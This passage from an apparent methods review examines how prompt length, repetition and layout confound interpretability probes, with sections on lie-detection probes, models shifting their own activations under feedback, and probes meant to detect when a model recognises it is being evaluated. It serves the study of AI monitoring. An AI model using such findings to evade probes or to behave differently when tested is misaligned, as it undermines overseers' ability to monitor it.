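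Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them changed the sign of the pooled result, giving correlations of −0.098 and −0.162. Restricting the analysis to three-digit numbers avoids this problem, because every score then combines the same number of tokens. The correlations were then −0.050 and −0.048, and only the second had a 95% interval that excluded zero. These scores come from outputs rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to a probe score.

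Averaging per token removes the effect of length only if the total is proportional to length. Suppose a model writes three hedges in every answer plus one per 100 tokens. A 200-token answer then has 5 hedges, or 2.5 per 100 tokens, while a 1,000-token answer has 13, or 1.3 per 100. The rate falls with length even though both answers follow the same rule. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, dividing the hedge count by length lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611, whereas regressing out length brought it below chance. A researcher who had only divided by length might have reported a modest hedging signal.

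### Hallucination detectors and simple length statistics

*The Illusion of Progress* (August 2025) compared established hallucination detectors with three simple length statistics: the length of a single answer, the average length of several sampled answers, and the standard deviation of their lengths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions from NQ-Open (3,610 questions), TriviaQA (3,842) and SQuAD (4,150). For each question, the study sampled ten answers to measure uncertainty, plus one low-temperature answer, which GPT-4o-mini marked as correct or incorrect.

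The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets and each detector's correlation with answer length.

| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.436 | 0.631 |
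| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.751 | 0.610 | | |

EigenScore and effective rank, the detectors in this table that use the structure of the model's activations, correlate strongly with length in both models. On Mistral, average length beat every detector except semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning. On Llama, the standard deviation of length narrowly beat EigenScore but did worse than the three detectors at the top of the table.

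The length statistics look slightly better here than they would in practice, because the best one differs between the models. The standard deviation of length was the strongest on Llama and the weakest on Mistral. Someone who had chosen average length in advance would have beaten only effective rank on Llama. The comparison also doesn't measure what EigenScore would retain with length held fixed, so the case for length as the explanation rests on the high correlations as well as the similar performance. Normalising for length isn't a control for it either, since length-normalised entropy still had a correlation of −0.753 with length on Mistral.

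Length can affect the labels too. Many earlier evaluations counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE, was at least 0.3. In the study's Mistral data, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below that threshold, whether or not they were factually right. A detector that responds to length can therefore score well because the labels also depend on length. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times, without changing their content, raised the ROUGE-based AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. When Mistral's prompts contained no example answers, EigenScore's average was 0.817 with ROUGE labels and 0.656 with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

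Simple length rules are still hard to beat on some tasks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained probes to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. On 818 cases, one probe scored 0.429 and a rule based on length scored 0.446, and the interval for the difference included zero. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 0.026 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.050) with one weighting of the training data. With another weighting, the lead was 0.017 and the interval included zero.

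Researchers who compare language models with brains met the same problem earlier. An influential 2021 study reported that GPT2-XL's activations accounted for all the explainable variance in one set of brain scans of people reading short passages. When Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data from its two experiments, they found that sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 39% and 61% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Adding static word vectors, which are the same for a word in any context, raised this to 81% and 90%. For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100% of the variance it explained, which removed one argument that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like. Later work has used stricter controls. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, found that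 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and metric met a criterion that required beating matched controls for timing, word order and the size of the representation.

### Reasoning paths under four corrections

Some claims have survived a correction for length, though not always in their original form. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treated a model's activations over successive tokens as a path, which they sampled every ten tokens. They compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems from each of competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once).

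The main measure, directness, is the straight-line distance from the first activation to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. Longer paths score lower almost automatically. In a random walk of $N$ equal steps, the path length grows with $N$, but the typical distance from the start grows only with $\sqrt N$. Directness is therefore roughly $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems produce longer reasoning, so their paths would look less direct even if nothing else changed.

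In the raw data, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for reasoning models on the programming problems. To control for text length $N$, Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on $\log N$ for each model and layer, then correlated the residuals with difficulty. The median for reasoning models became +0.41, compared with −0.04 for instruction-tuned models. The gap between the two groups was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and almost absent in satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24).

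If a correlation changes sign after a correction, the correction may have removed too much. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with $N^{-1/2}$ in place of $\log N$, with logarithms of both directness and length, and with length bands. The gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on programming problems remained under all four corrections, but its size varied. The rank correlation with the original results was 0.96 for $N^{-1/2}$, −0.003 for logarithms of both variables, and −0.62 for length bands, so the estimates for individual models depended heavily on the form of the correction.

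A second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, was more consistent in this sense, with agreements of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.50. However, its median correlation with difficulty ranged from −0.50 to practically zero (−0.02) across the four corrections, and its residuals were still moderately correlated with length after the main correction. There is good evidence that length distorted the raw comparison. There is also some evidence that reasoning models take more direct paths on hard programming problems, but the strength of that effect is uncertain.

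### Is a repeated "Note:" a fair control?

Nyoma tested whether prompt length explains the difference in residual rank between honest answers and lies. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 20 geography questions honestly when given short, direct prompts and falsely when given longer roleplay prompts. The average residual rank was 0.160 for the honest prompts and 0.238 for the lies, a ratio of 1.489. Nyoma then put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of each honest prompt until it was as long as the matching lie prompt. The honest average rose to 0.179 and the ratio fell to 1.326, but the lie still had the higher residual rank for all 20 questions and the AUROC stayed at 1.000. Nyoma concludes that deception, not length, causes the gap.

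Padding removed about a quarter of the average difference between lies and honest answers, yet the AUROC stayed at 1. AUROC is 1 whenever every lie scores higher than every honest answer, however small the gap, so an unchanged AUROC doesn't rule out an effect of length.

The choice of filler matters even more, because near-identical vectors add little rank. Suppose a text has 40 token vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. Its residual rank is 0.80. Adding 30 more vectors at right angles to all the others raises it to 0.89, but adding 30 copies of a single new one lowers it to 0.73, even though the number of tokens is the same. The copies create only one new direction, and its singular value of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, is by far the largest, so it enters the top eight and reduces the share left in the residual.

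The residual rank rose in Nyoma's experiment, so either the activations of the "Note:" tokens weren't exact copies of each other or the filler also changed the activations of the question that followed. Each repetition has a different position and a different number of earlier tokens to attend to. But repeated tokens probably add much less rank than the same number of tokens of roleplay instructions. The padding matched the number of rows in the matrix but not the amount of varied text, and a longer prompt more plausibly raises this statistic by adding varied text. A roleplay prompt of the same length that asks for the true answer would be a fairer control.

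Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to this. The model had to invent a lie in a bluffing game, while a control prompt of nearly the same length asked it to help a teammate by telling the truth. The lie had the higher residual rank in all 24 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 from Phi-3-mini. Because both prompts contain ordinary instructions, this is better evidence against a pure length effect than the padding is, although the prompts still differ in wording. The residual rank rose further when Nyoma also told the models to conceal the lie, but Nyoma doesn't attribute that rise to concealment, because the concealment prompt was longer.

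Padding can also distort a measurement. Nyoma trained deception probes on one model and tested them on another, describing activations by their similarity to a shared set of prompts so that they were comparable across models. When the honest prompts were padded, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the ranking had reversed, as it did for the malicious-intent probes. The filler itself had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original transfer depended on length. Nyoma leaves the question open and suggests a control that uses only the answer tokens.

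### When length and the signal have a common cause

A correlation with length isn't always a reason to remove the effect of length. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) predicts whether a short factual answer is correct from how strongly the model favours one option for the answer's first token. This score had an average AUROC of 0.820 over three models and two datasets, and a weak negative correlation with answer length, between −0.11 and −0.25.

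The model computes this score before writing the rest of the answer, so the answer's length can't have affected it in any of the ways described above. Gabriel and Wang suggest that the score correlates with length because wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident. With correctness held fixed, the correlation was only −0.02 to −0.04 on PopQA, but on TriviaQA it was still about −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral. Perhaps activations at the first token already encode the answer's eventual length, which would fit the finding that activations encode how much output remains. Regressing out length here would remove part of the correctness signal that the score is supposed to measure.

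The exam researcher may face a similar choice. If the exam prompts are longer because the questions are wordier, the researcher should hold length fixed. But if part of the extra length is an instruction such as "you have 30 minutes to complete this test", deleting it to equalise the token counts would remove what makes the prompt a test. It would be better to keep the instruction and add an equally long one about something else to the chat messages.

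## Does repetition explain the difference?

Two prompts of the same length can differ in how much of their text is repeated. Equalising token counts doesn't remove the recurring words "question", "option" and "answer" from the exam prompts, and padding with copies of one word adds more repetition.

An experiment may repeat a single word within a prompt, as with "option", or a whole sentence or instruction, for example when an experimenter writes "this is a test" before every question or has a model repeat one sentence for 50 turns. A model may also repeat words in its own output. Experimenters can test the effect of repetition in a prompt directly by varying it. How often a model writes a word is an outcome of the run, so claims about output vocabulary usually rest on correlations, which are harder to interpret.

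### How a transformer handles repeated text

Suppose a prompt mentions "Priya Lindqvist" twice. At the second "Priya", some attention heads, called induction heads, look up the token that followed the first "Priya" and copy it, which makes "Lindqvist" a likely next token. Text is generally easier to predict when it repeats, so a direction that seems to encode confidence or recognition may only encode that the next token is easy to predict.

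Each further copy of a text does not necessarily push the activations further in the same direction. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. Their prompts contain a question, $N$ copies of a block of text that asserts some answer, and a fixed ending. They study how the activation at one token of that ending changes as $N$ grows.

The main reason is that attention computes a weighted average. In a simplified version, the text outside the repeated block has a total weight of $P$ and average content $p$, and each copy of the block has weight $C$ and content $c$. An attention head's output is then

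$$\frac{P\,p+N\,C\,c}{P+N\,C}$$

If $P$ is ten times $C$, one copy makes up 9% of the average, ten make up 50%, 100 make up 91% and 1,000 make up 99%. Adding copies therefore changes the output a lot at first and then hardly at all.

Real attention weights also depend on the distance between tokens. In models with rotary position embeddings, which encode distance as a rotation, the weights oscillate as distance grows. Hu and colleagues prove that these oscillations average out over many copies. They also prove that matching tokens in later copies get nearly identical activations, so the same argument applies at the next layer. The activation at the chosen token therefore approaches a limit at every layer. The proof assumes that activations stay bounded, rotary embeddings are the only source of positional information, and the context window is infinite.

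Hu and colleagues tested this on six models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 copies. They projected activations onto the direction that separates the repeated answer from the model's original one. At 1,000 copies, the projections had settled in 87% to 100% of layers by a loose criterion and in 34% to 95% by the strictest one, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of block. The limit is therefore a decent approximation at 1,000 copies, at least along this direction.

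Repetition can be a problem even though its effect has a limit. In some of these experiments the activation settled on the side of the repeated answer, and in others it stayed on the side of the original. Repetition alone can make a score climb over the first few copies and then level off, so a plateau isn't evidence that the model has entered some special state. A researcher who compares 500 copies with 1,000 may also miss an effect that would be obvious between one copy and twenty.

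### Crossing repetition with the claimed property

Suppose a researcher claims that sustained self-examination puts a model into a distinctive internal state, because the score on some direction is higher after "Describe your own processing" given twenty times than after "Describe a river's course" given once. These prompts differ in both self-reference and repetition, so either could explain the higher score. To separate them, the researcher needs prompts that give each instruction once and prompts that give it twenty times, with the two instructions equal in token length. Every prompt should end with the same neutral sentence, and the researcher should read the activations there.

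The means below are invented.

| Instruction | Given once | Given twenty times | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Self-referential | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The original comparison gives a difference of 4.0 (5.0 against 1.0), which looks impressive. Comparing the two repeated versions brings it down to 1.0, but the same gap exists when the model sees each instruction only once, so it could come from the words "your own processing". The interaction removes this too:

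$$I=(5.0-2.0)-(4.0-1.0)=0$$

Repeating the self-referential instruction has no more effect than repeating the one about the river. If the last cell had been 8.0, the interaction would have been 3.0, and the researcher would have some evidence that repeated self-examination is special. A researcher who claims only that self-referential instructions differ from neutral ones doesn't need an interaction. The 1.0 gap is the relevant result for that claim, but it is difficult to rule out vocabulary as the cause.

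An interaction can still arise simply because the researcher averages activations over the whole prompt. A 10-token instruction makes up 20% of a 50-token prompt, but twenty copies make up 83% of the resulting 240 tokens, so any difference in vocabulary counts for more in the repeated versions. The researcher should therefore read the activations at a shared final sentence, although the model can still attend to the instructions when processing that sentence.

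The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the score. A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and a rise from 0.88 to 0.95 are both steps of about one unit in log-odds, the scale on which a logistic probe sums its weighted inputs. On the probability scale, the two rises differ by 0.16, which looks like an interaction. Computing the interaction before converting the probe's output to a probability is safer.

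The same design works for names. A prompt about the model might use the model's name ten times, while the control mentions a person once and then says "she". The researcher should test both the model's name and a person's name, each with ten mentions and with one mention followed by pronouns. The two names should have the same number of tokens, because copying makes the later tokens of a long repeated name very predictable. If ten mentions of "Priya" raise the score as much as ten mentions of the model's name, repetition is enough to explain the rise.

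### Can models control their own activations?

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, that depended on the model's activations on it along a chosen direction. The model then had to imitate one of the labels in a new sentence. Its activations moved towards the requested label, and moved further when the prompt contained more examples. The effect was largest for a direction a classifier had learned from the moral labels.

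A model could succeed at this task by noticing that the label-1 sentences are about kindness and writing another kind sentence. Ji-An and colleagues recognized that the written words might produce part of the effect, so they also ran a version in which a randomly chosen sentence replaced the model's own. The effect became much smaller, and close to zero in early layers, but it didn't disappear. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the examples still reveal what the labels mean. The model may prepare to write something kind, and this preparation could show up in the activations while it processes the substitute sentence. On this account, the activations do change, but the model doesn't need access to them to change them.

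Aoki and colleagues removed the examples and had the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it saw a score from 0 to 100, and the model's task was to maximise that score. In the first condition, the score rose with the output of a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. The second condition showed 100 minus that score, and the third showed random numbers. The experiment covered four Llama and Qwen models, five layers of each, and about 250 sentences per dataset.

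On the sentiment dataset at the middle layer, the probe output rose over the session whether the score rewarded the rise, rewarded the opposite or was random. The rise in the first condition therefore doesn't show by itself that the model was learning to raise its score. The growing conversation probably caused it. Every turn adds both another copy of the sentence and more text, so this experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of length. To do that, the researchers would need sessions of equal length with a different sentence at each turn.

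The main test compared the two opposing scoring rules at the final turn. Of 120 tests, 45 were significant after correction for multiple testing, and 24 of those came from the sentiment dataset. All effects were below half a standard deviation. Half of the tests measured the label the model gave the sentence when asked, and the other 60 measured its activations. Of the activation tests, 24 were significant in the expected direction, but at least 11 had one-sided p-values above 0.99, which means a clear difference in the opposite direction. It is therefore fair to say that Aoki and colleagues found some effects but no reliable control.

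The opposing rules also change the visible text. If the probe gives a sentence 0.7, one condition displays 70 and the other 30. A run of high scores may read as praise and make the context more positive, which would look like the model controlling a sentiment probe. For a sentence that starts at 0.3, the same effect would push the probe against the instruction. This might account for some of the significant results in both directions, though nobody has tested it on these data.

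Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, avoid this problem by keeping the scoring rule the same and changing the instruction. They placed one fixed sentence in the model's reply for 30 turns and told the model either to raise or to lower the score. Each session had counterparts with random scores. The measure of control is

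$$(\text{real}-\text{random})_{\text{raise}}-(\text{real}-\text{random})_{\text{lower}}$$

This is an interaction, like the one in the invented table. The subtraction inside each bracket removes any effect of repetition and length that doesn't depend on the scores, along with any direct effect of the word "high" or "low" in the instruction. The subtraction between brackets removes any effect of real scores that is the same under both instructions. This second subtraction mattered for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, where real scores shifted the activations in the same direction under both instructions.

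The study used 40 sentences, ten models and 42 measures of activations. Some of the measures were probes for familiar concepts, but most were directions or geometric properties with no obvious meaning. On the study's scale, 100 points cover the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of a reference set of sentences. Three models moved their activations in the instructed direction: Qwen3.5-27B by 1.8 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B by 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

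The evidence is better for the two Qwen models than for Gemma. Their effect appeared within a few turns and persisted, whether or not the prompt explained how the score was computed. Gemma's appeared only in the last turns, and at turn 30 it was visible only with the explanation. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 40 sentences, so they don't cover the uncertainty from the choice of these 42 measures. That uncertainty matters most for an effect of 0.4. Baldelli and colleagues also note that random scores might act differently under the two instructions, in which case the subtraction wouldn't remove their influence.

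Models had a much larger effect when they could write their own sentences. Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its activations by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. To test whether access to their own activations helped, Baldelli and colleagues had the models write sentences for each other and scored the other model's activations. The two successful writers moved the other models' activations by similar amounts, so their success came at least partly from learning which sentences score well. Gemma was the best at writing such sentences but had the smallest effect of the three models when the sentence was fixed, which suggests that these are different abilities.

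The two 2026 studies don't really conflict. Aoki and colleagues didn't test any of the three models that showed an effect. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B, which had 6 significant results out of 30 in one and practically no effect in the other. The original claim still holds, but in a much weaker form. Word choice explains a good part of the large effects, and what remains is a small effect in a few newer models.

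### Does a model's vocabulary track its activations?

In *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026), the repetition is in the model's own output. Dadfar prompted the model to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "What are you?", and to invent words for what it finds. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, Dadfar counted "loop", "recursive", "circular" and related words. The count correlated at 0.44 with the autocorrelation of the activations, which measures how closely the size of the activation at each token follows the size at the previous token. Dadfar concludes that these words track a real property of the model's processing.

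Repetition could produce the correlation without any self-observation. A run that gets stuck writing nearly identical numbered lines will repeat the same words, and its activations may also follow a more regular pattern, in which case the two measures would correlate. Dadfar tested several simpler explanations, first using 25 ordinary descriptions for each group of words. For "loop", the topics were roller coasters, knitting, music production, feedback systems and motorway interchanges. Dadfar repeated this test with Qwen 2.5-32B, where other words had the strongest correlations.

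| Model and word group | Activation measure | Self-examination (50 runs) | Description (25 runs) | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Llama, "surge" | Peak size | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, "mirror" | Slow oscillation | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "expand" | Slow oscillation | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "resonance" | Peak size | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

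The correlations are Dadfar's, and the p-values come from applying Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, to the correlations and sample sizes. The p-values are needed because two correlations don't necessarily differ when one is significant and the other isn't, a pattern Dadfar treats as evidence of specificity. With 25 runs, the study had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.53. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, so it only just reaches the correlation in the other condition.

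On this test, the main result, for "loop", is suggestive at best, while the results for "mirror" and "expand" are stronger. The approximation probably overstates the strength of the evidence, since the 25 descriptions cover only five topics and aren't fully independent. "Expand" also has a rank correlation of only 0.30 during self-examination, compared with 0.57 for "mirror", so a few extreme runs may contribute a lot to its 0.58 correlation. "Surge" also correlated with peak activation size in the ordinary descriptions used as a control, so Dadfar doesn't count it as specific to self-examination.

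The descriptions also differ from the self-examination runs in format. One condition has 1,000 numbered observations about the model, and the other has ordinary prose about roller coasters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of self-reference from that of repetitive format. The study lacks the condition that would separate them, 1,000 numbered observations about a roller coaster. Dadfar ran a similar condition, with numbered observations of a forest at dawn, but in the part of the study that used closed models. Those sessions produced no introspective vocabulary, which is evidence about the models' words but not about their activations.

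Length could also explain the difference. Dadfar doesn't remove its effect from the word counts, arguing that deeper self-examination produces both more text and more introspective words. Dadfar responds to the length objection by noting that the descriptions were longer and had about nine times as many "loop" words (39 per run against 4.4), yet showed no correlation. This doesn't rule out length, because a correlation depends on how much length varies between runs, not on its average. If the descriptions were all about equally long, length could produce a correlation among the self-examination runs but not among the descriptions.

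Dadfar did correct the oscillation measure for length by dividing it by the number of tokens. The correlations for "mirror" and "expand" barely changed (0.60 and 0.59). A fourth Qwen result, which linked "resonance" to faster oscillations, fell from 0.45 to −0.04, and Dadfar reports it as a null result.

The last control tested ten common words, including "the", "and" and "question", against five activation measures in the Llama runs. Of the 50 tests, 16 were significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Most of the significant tests involved the uncorrected oscillation measure, whose correlation with "the" reached 0.65. For autocorrelation, the highest correlation was 0.40, with "pull", the prompt's name for one numbered observation. Dadfar sets this result aside because "pull" reflects the method and tracks output dynamics by design. But this means a count of "pull" may measure how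 much repetitive, numbered text a run contains, which is a good reason to take the result seriously.

Whether "loop" adds anything to "pull" depends on how closely the two counts go together. Write $r_L$ and $r_P$ for their correlations with autocorrelation and $r_{LP}$ for their correlation with each other. The correlation for "loop" with "pull" held fixed is

$$\frac{r_L-r_P\,r_{LP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_P^2)(1-r_{LP}^2)}}$$

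With $r_L=0.44$ and $r_P=0.40$, this gives 0.30 if the two counts correlate at 0.5, and 0.22 if they correlate at 0.8. With 50 runs, a correlation needs to be about 0.28 to be significant, so whether the result is significant depends on how strongly the two counts correlate.

As a stronger test for future work, Dadfar suggests checking whether autocorrelation is higher in the stretches of a run where "loop" appears than in the rest of that run. This would remove differences between runs, such as total length. The test would still need a control for local repetition, because a stretch in which the model keeps writing "loop" is likely to be repetitive in other ways.

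## Is the probe reading the layout of the prompt?

Even when the exam prompts and chat messages match in length and repetition, only the exam prompts have lettered options. If this layout appears exactly when the model is being tested, the researcher needs to add test items that look like chat messages and chat messages that look like exam questions.

### Crossing the property with the layout

Adding these prompts gives a 2×2 design that crosses the claimed property with layout, as with repetition. The numbers below are invented average scores on the "being tested" direction.

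| | Laid out as an exam question | Written as a casual message |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | 9 | 2 |
| Ordinary request | 8 | 1 |

The original comparison was 9 against 1, a difference of 8. Being a test item adds only 1 point in either layout, while the exam layout adds 7 points for both test items and ordinary requests. A classifier that responds only to layout would get both of the new cells wrong, labeling the casual test items as ordinary and the exam-style requests as tests.

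Researchers usually fill the new cells by rewriting existing prompts. "My bread didn't rise, what went wrong?" might become "Which of these most often prevents dough from rising?" with four options. The topic stays the same, but the rewriter has to invent wrong answers and drop the personal situation. Many requests, such as asking for a poem, have no sensible multiple-choice version, so the rewritten prompts cover a narrower range of topics. If a language model rewrites the prompts in only one cell, its style becomes another difference between the cells. To control for that, the same model can reword other prompts without changing their layout.

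### What happens when a chat request becomes an exam question?

Much of the interest in these probes comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which reported that activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguish evaluation from deployment (ordinary use). On questions labelled as one or the other, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. But counting special characters is a weak test for layout because it ignores how the characters are arranged. They also noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that maths questions from real users tended to score as test-like.

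In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026), Viliana Devbunova collected prompts for all four cells. The standard evaluation items came from the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths). The ordinary requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. The conversational evaluation items were the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.

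To fill the last cell, DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT requests by the benchmark they could fit and rewrote the suitable ones in that benchmark's format. For multiple-choice rewrites, it was told to give exactly four options, with no explanation, no indication of the right answer and no mention of an evaluation.

The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark items and 113 for the raw chat requests. Devbunova matched the two distributions in 30 length bins, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe trained only on benchmark items and ordinary chat requests, as in earlier work. The paired probe trained on all four cells, with a fifth of the data held out for testing. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

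| Probe | Benchmark items | Conversational evaluation items | Chat requests | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified almost every example in both new cells, as a layout classifier would. It got between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten requests wrong at each of the five layers in the paper's full table.

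A rewrite changes more than layout, but neither a formal tone nor DeepSeek-V3's involvement is enough to explain the 94.5%. Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 reword the chat requests in a formal, academic tone without giving them a benchmark structure, and the standard probe classified almost none of those as evaluation.

Devbunova also checked whether the probe was responding to leaked answers, since some rewrites contained an "Answer:" field or options that DeepSeek had already filled in. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these additions and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect. This is probably because the probe used the last token, and removing the answers makes the rewrites end more like benchmark questions. Some of the 94.5% may therefore come from how the prompts end rather than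 from their layout as a whole.

The study shows convincingly that a standard probe can't separate evaluation from benchmark format. The probe's answers may not have been mistakes, though. The "deployment" label records where a request came from, but after DeepSeek rewrites that request as a four-option question with no context, a careful person would probably call it a test too. A model that accurately represents what tests look like could therefore produce the same result. Devbunova claims only that these probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

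Models' own answers also depend on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test whether 32 models could tell evaluation from deployment. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the 2×2 data. It did well on benchmark items but got nearly all the rewritten chat requests wrong.

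On a different dataset, Nayan and colleagues found that probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 even when paraphrasing badly disrupted the models' answers. They take this as evidence for a representation that doesn't depend on format. But a paraphrase keeps the topic of the original prompt, so cues from the content could also explain why the probes still worked.

A larger model than Devbunova's might rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons that models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gave for their judgements, compared with about 60% for models near 12 billion. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, and the study covered only six models.

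### Did the paired probe learn to recognise its sources?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation once format no longer predicted the label. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to recognise the source datasets. All the evaluation items came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and all the deployment items came from ShareGPT, either directly or through DeepSeek, so source still predicted the label.

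The perfect score on the MuTual items makes this explanation more likely. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, which is a line one person says to another, without a question about the dialogue to show that it is a test. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from such a line that it came from an evaluation. But a probe could identify it as a MuTual line by its style, or by its length, since MuTual lines are naturally shorter and the length matching covered only the benchmark items and chat requests.

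Recognition of sources also explains the paper's results on safety benchmarks better than a general concept of evaluation does. The paired probe classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests for testing models, as deployment. Devbunova takes this to mean that such probes aren't general safety monitors. Like the MuTual lines, these prompts come from evaluation datasets but needn't look like test questions. Yet the probe classified every held-out item from MuTual as evaluation, and MuTual was in its training data, while AdvBench and HarmBench weren't.

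The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% on rewritten requests is also ambiguous. The rewrites share topics with the original ShareGPT requests and are the only prompts in the training data that DeepSeek wrote. The random split can also put a chat request in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, so a probe that had memorized the topic would get the rewrite right.

Two further checks would need no new prompts. The first is to train a probe on only the conversational cells and test it on the benchmark-style ones. A probe that had learned to tell MuTual from ShareGPT might then fail. Success would still be hard to interpret, because ShareGPT topics appear in both formats.

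The other check is to train a probe on a grouping that matches no property under study, with benchmark items and ordinary chat requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If each of these four cells forms its own cluster in the activations, a linear probe with thousands of inputs can generally separate any two clusters from the other two. If this probe were about as accurate as the paired probe, that would show that the paired probe could reach its accuracy even if the activations didn't represent evaluation.

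### A design in which source can't predict the label

To settle the question, each item should appear in all four combinations of layout and stated reader. The researcher could take items from several exam and chat collections, write each one in both layouts, and place each version once after "An examiner will mark your answer to this" and once after "A neighbour will read your answer to this". The source and topic would then be the same under both labels. All versions of an item should stay in the same fold, one model should do all the rewriting, and every prompt should end with the same tokens.

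Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting a probe's accuracy in predicting the source alongside its accuracy in predicting the target. In this design, high accuracy on the source would be harmless, since knowing the source wouldn't help predict the target. The probe could still learn the word "examiner", so the test prompts need sources and framings that weren't in the training data.

This design tests whether activations reflect the model being told that the prompt is a test, but the original claim was often that a model recognises a test without being told. When a test is unannounced, neither the dataset nor the wording shows what the model inferred from a particular prompt, so the researcher needs another way to label it.

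### Matched pairs, tested on unmatched prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic but announce different audiences. One prompt in a pair might begin with "You are talking to a real user:" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Layout and source therefore can't contribute much to the direction itself.

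They then used the direction to distinguish 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 in WildChat, another collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. Random directions stayed near 0.5, which shows that not just any direction would give this result.

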